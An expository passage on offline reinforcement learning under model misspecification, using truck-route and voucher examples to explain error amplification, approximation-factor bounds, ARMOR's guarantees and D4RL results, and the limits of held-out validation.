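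No fixed q is correct, because the on-time rate depends on how many trucks take each road. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the general case, in which the probabilities in a merged state are averages of the true ones, weighted by how often each original state appears in the data. The model is therefore right about the policy that produced the data, for which it predicts exactly 0.775, but it may be badly wrong about a policy that visits the states in different proportions.

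### Errors where the old policy rarely went

The merged model's on-time probability is off by 0.03 on the highway and by 0.57 on the mountain road. Across the logged trips, the mean squared error is 0.017. If every truck takes the mountain road, the error is 0.325, or 19 times as large. It could have grown at most 20-fold, because the mountain road's share of trips rises from 5% to 100%.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that a change of policy can amplify regression error even when the class contains a much better function. Suppose some function in the class is off by at most ε everywhere, and let C be the largest factor by which any situation becomes more frequent under the new policy. Even with infinite data, ordinary least squares can pick a function whose squared error under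 the new policy is C · ε².

Suppose C = 25 and ε = 0.1, and one candidate model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is exact in 96% of the logged situations and off by 0.5 in the other 4%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01 on the log, so least squares would choose the second if it fit even slightly better. If the new policy spends all its time in the 4%, the second model's error there is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first.

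Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only in situations where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. Here, this leaves out the 96%, where the predictions differ by only 0.1, and the first candidate wins on the rest. With infinite data, the method's squared error is at most 17ε² for any C, so the proven limit improves on least squares only if C is above 17. The method also doesn't appear to be computationally practical.

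Amortila and colleagues also apply the method to offline reinforcement learning, where it reduces the loss from misspecification, relative to the best policy, from the order of ε√C/(1 − γ) to ε/(1 − γ). This requires data that cover every policy the method might choose, and a class that is nearly right at every state and action. If the class is nearly right only on average over the data, the amplification is unavoidable.

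ARMOR has the same weakness. Its second theorem limits how far the new policy can fall short of any competing policy, and the limit is proportional to

( √C₁ + √C₂ ) · Vmax/(1 − γ) · √( log(K/δ) / n )

where C₁ and C₂ measure how much larger the candidate models' errors can be along the competing and reference policies than in the data, and Vmax is the highest possible return. With misspecification, a term of up to nε joins the logarithm. Dividing by n leaves ε, so this part of the limit stays constant as data accumulate, and both coverage factors multiply it.

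None of this helps the truck company, because no single value of q is accurate for both roads. The best compromise, 0.5, is off by 0.3 on each, and the planner would still switch.

### How small the amplification can be

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, ask how well any method can do with infinite data. They study the simpler task of estimating one fixed policy's value function as a weighted sum of given features. The approximation factor is the method's error divided by the error of the best such weighted sum, so a factor of 1 is ideal.

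| What the data contain | Measure of error | Best possible factor | Method that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state, each recorded separately | average or worst state | 1 | estimate the true model, then approximate its values |
| Every state, but only through the features | worst state | 2/(1 − γ) | merged-state model |
| Possibly only some states | worst state | about 1 + (1 + γ)/σ | LSTD |
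| Possibly only some states, or states seen only through the features | average over the data | about √( 1 + (γκ/σ′)² ) | LSTD |

LSTD (least-squares temporal differences) chooses weights so that, on average over the data, a state's value matches its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The number σ and its rescaled version σ′ measure how firmly the data determine those weights, and are near zero when very different weights fit almost equally well. The number κ is large when states that are common in the data lead to states that are rare in it.

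In the last two rows, "about" means that the upper and lower bounds agree to within roughly a factor of two when the amplification is large. The lower bound for the worst-state error in the third row is 1/2 + γ/σ when γ is above about 0.7. Amortila and colleagues construct such problems so that different true value functions produce identical data, which means no method can avoid a large error in them.

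A voucher that pays 1 point on its first use and nothing afterwards illustrates the factor 2/(1 − γ). Each record covers a single use without noting whether the voucher was new, and 99% of the records happen to be first uses. With γ = 0.95, the true value of a new voucher is 1 point and that of a used one is 0. A class that does not distinguish the two must assign them the same value, and the best choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for each.

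In the merged-state model, the voucher instead pays 0.99 on every use forever, so it is worth 0.99/0.05 = 19.8. For a used voucher, the error is nearly 40 times the best possible error, which is close to 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because a second kind of voucher, which pays 1 point with 99% probability on every use, would produce the same records and really be worth 19.8. A method that gives a lower value from these records is wrong about the second voucher, even though the class can represent that voucher's value exactly.

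### ARMOR's experiments

The neural-network version of ARMOR trains one network as the model instead of computing a version space. Training penalizes the network for fitting the data badly and rewards it for making the learned policy look worse than the reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this version on D4RL, a standard collection of data from simulated robots, where a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

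In the first test, the reference policy was trained to imitate the data. Over nine datasets of walking and running robots, ARMOR's average score was 87.6, compared with 31.9 for imitation alone and 88.0 for ATAC, an earlier method that also uses relative pessimism but learns no model. With human demonstrations of four tasks for a robot hand, ARMOR scored 72.8 on turning a pen but no more than 6.3 on the other three.

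The second test is closer to the safety claim. The reference policy imitated an expert and took actions missing from the data. ARMOR did no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and better on 5. On 12 of the 14, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR had learned without it, so a method that ignored the reference would have done worse than it. However, "no worse" is a lenient standard, since it only means that the confidence intervals overlapped. ARMOR's policy also added a correction to the reference's action, which made it easy to stay close to the reference.

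None of these experiments varied the misspecification. A neural network is unlikely to reproduce a physics simulator exactly, so realizability probably failed slightly in every run, but the researchers did not measure by how much. They also did not test a model class that leaves out something that matters, as the analyst's did with the two roads. They acknowledge that the guarantee can also fail if training stops before it finds a model close to the worst one.

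### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent offline theory often states the cost of misspecification openly. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the expected loss compared with the best policy. With infinite data and perfect planning, the part that remains has the form

2Rmax · √( 1 − exp( −c · ε_miss / (1 − γ) ) )

where ε_miss is the misspecification error and c is a constant. For small errors this grows with the square root of ε_miss, so the error has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise has a separate term in its proof for the "realizability gap".

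Extra structure can reduce the amplification of misspecification error. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies one-step choices in which similar actions have similar rewards. In the worst case, the error grows with the square root of the problem's complexity, but the paper proves that the growth is only logarithmic or slightly faster for some classes of smooth reward functions when the dataset is fixed.

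*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that an agent that keeps collecting data does not need realizability if one candidate is closer to the truth than all the others, by a fixed margin, at every state and action. The truck model does not meet this condition because q = 0.8 is closest to the truth on the highway and q = 0.2 is closest on the mountain road.

Research on robust planning has mostly not addressed the question. Its theory usually takes the uncertainty set as given and studies how to plan with it, as Jiang and Xie point out. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the true model lies in a set around a nominal one. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance based on ratios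 of probabilities. Under the usual definition, such a set excludes every model that allows a transition that has zero probability in the nominal model, however large its radius.

According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), misspecification and poor coverage make each other worse, and there is not yet a sharp theory of how they interact or of algorithms that are "both pessimistic and robust to model error."

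### Whether held-out data can detect the error

Planners usually check a learned model by testing how well it predicts records they set aside. The truck model would pass a simple version of this check, since 77% of the held-out trips would also arrive on time. ARMOR's version space would not reveal the problem either, because it only compares candidates with one another, and one candidate can fit the data clearly better than the rest and still be wrong.

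If the records show which road each truck took, the analyst can find the error by checking the roads separately or by fitting a richer model. A model with one probability per road gains about 0.039 in log-likelihood per trip, so after about 250 trips its lead should exceed the version space's limit of 9.9. But the analyst has to think of the right distinction, or use a class flexible enough to find it.

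In the voucher example, held-out data on single uses would not help, however much there was, because both kinds of voucher produce the same data. Complete histories would help, because the first kind pays once and then stops, while the second keeps paying. The lower bounds for states seen only through their features assume that the data consist of separate transitions, so they don't rule out a check that uses complete histories.

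A company with complete episodes can also estimate the new policy's return by importance sampling. Every mountain trip gets a weight of 20 and every highway trip a weight of zero, so the estimate is 0.05 · 20 · 0.30 = 0.30, which is correct. The method works well for a single decision, but Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

Choosing between value functions with held-out transitions is also surprisingly hard. The natural test measures the squared difference between a state's value and its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Randomness in the next state adds more to this difference for some value functions than for others, so a flat, wrong function can score better than the true one. Jiang and Xie describe a method, BVFT, that avoids this by merging state-action pairs whose values are nearly equal under each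 candidate. With returns up to 20 and values grouped in steps of 1, comparing two candidates takes about 400 groups. But one candidate has to be approximately right, and the data have to cover the places the policy would visit in each merged model, which is complicated to check.

Held-out data cannot test a model in states the old policy never visited. In the row of five cells, suppose every candidate model assigns a reward of at most 0.05 to the right end. ARMOR would then go left and earn 0.1, although the reference policy earns 1.0. The held-out moves would also all go left, so they would be consistent with the model.
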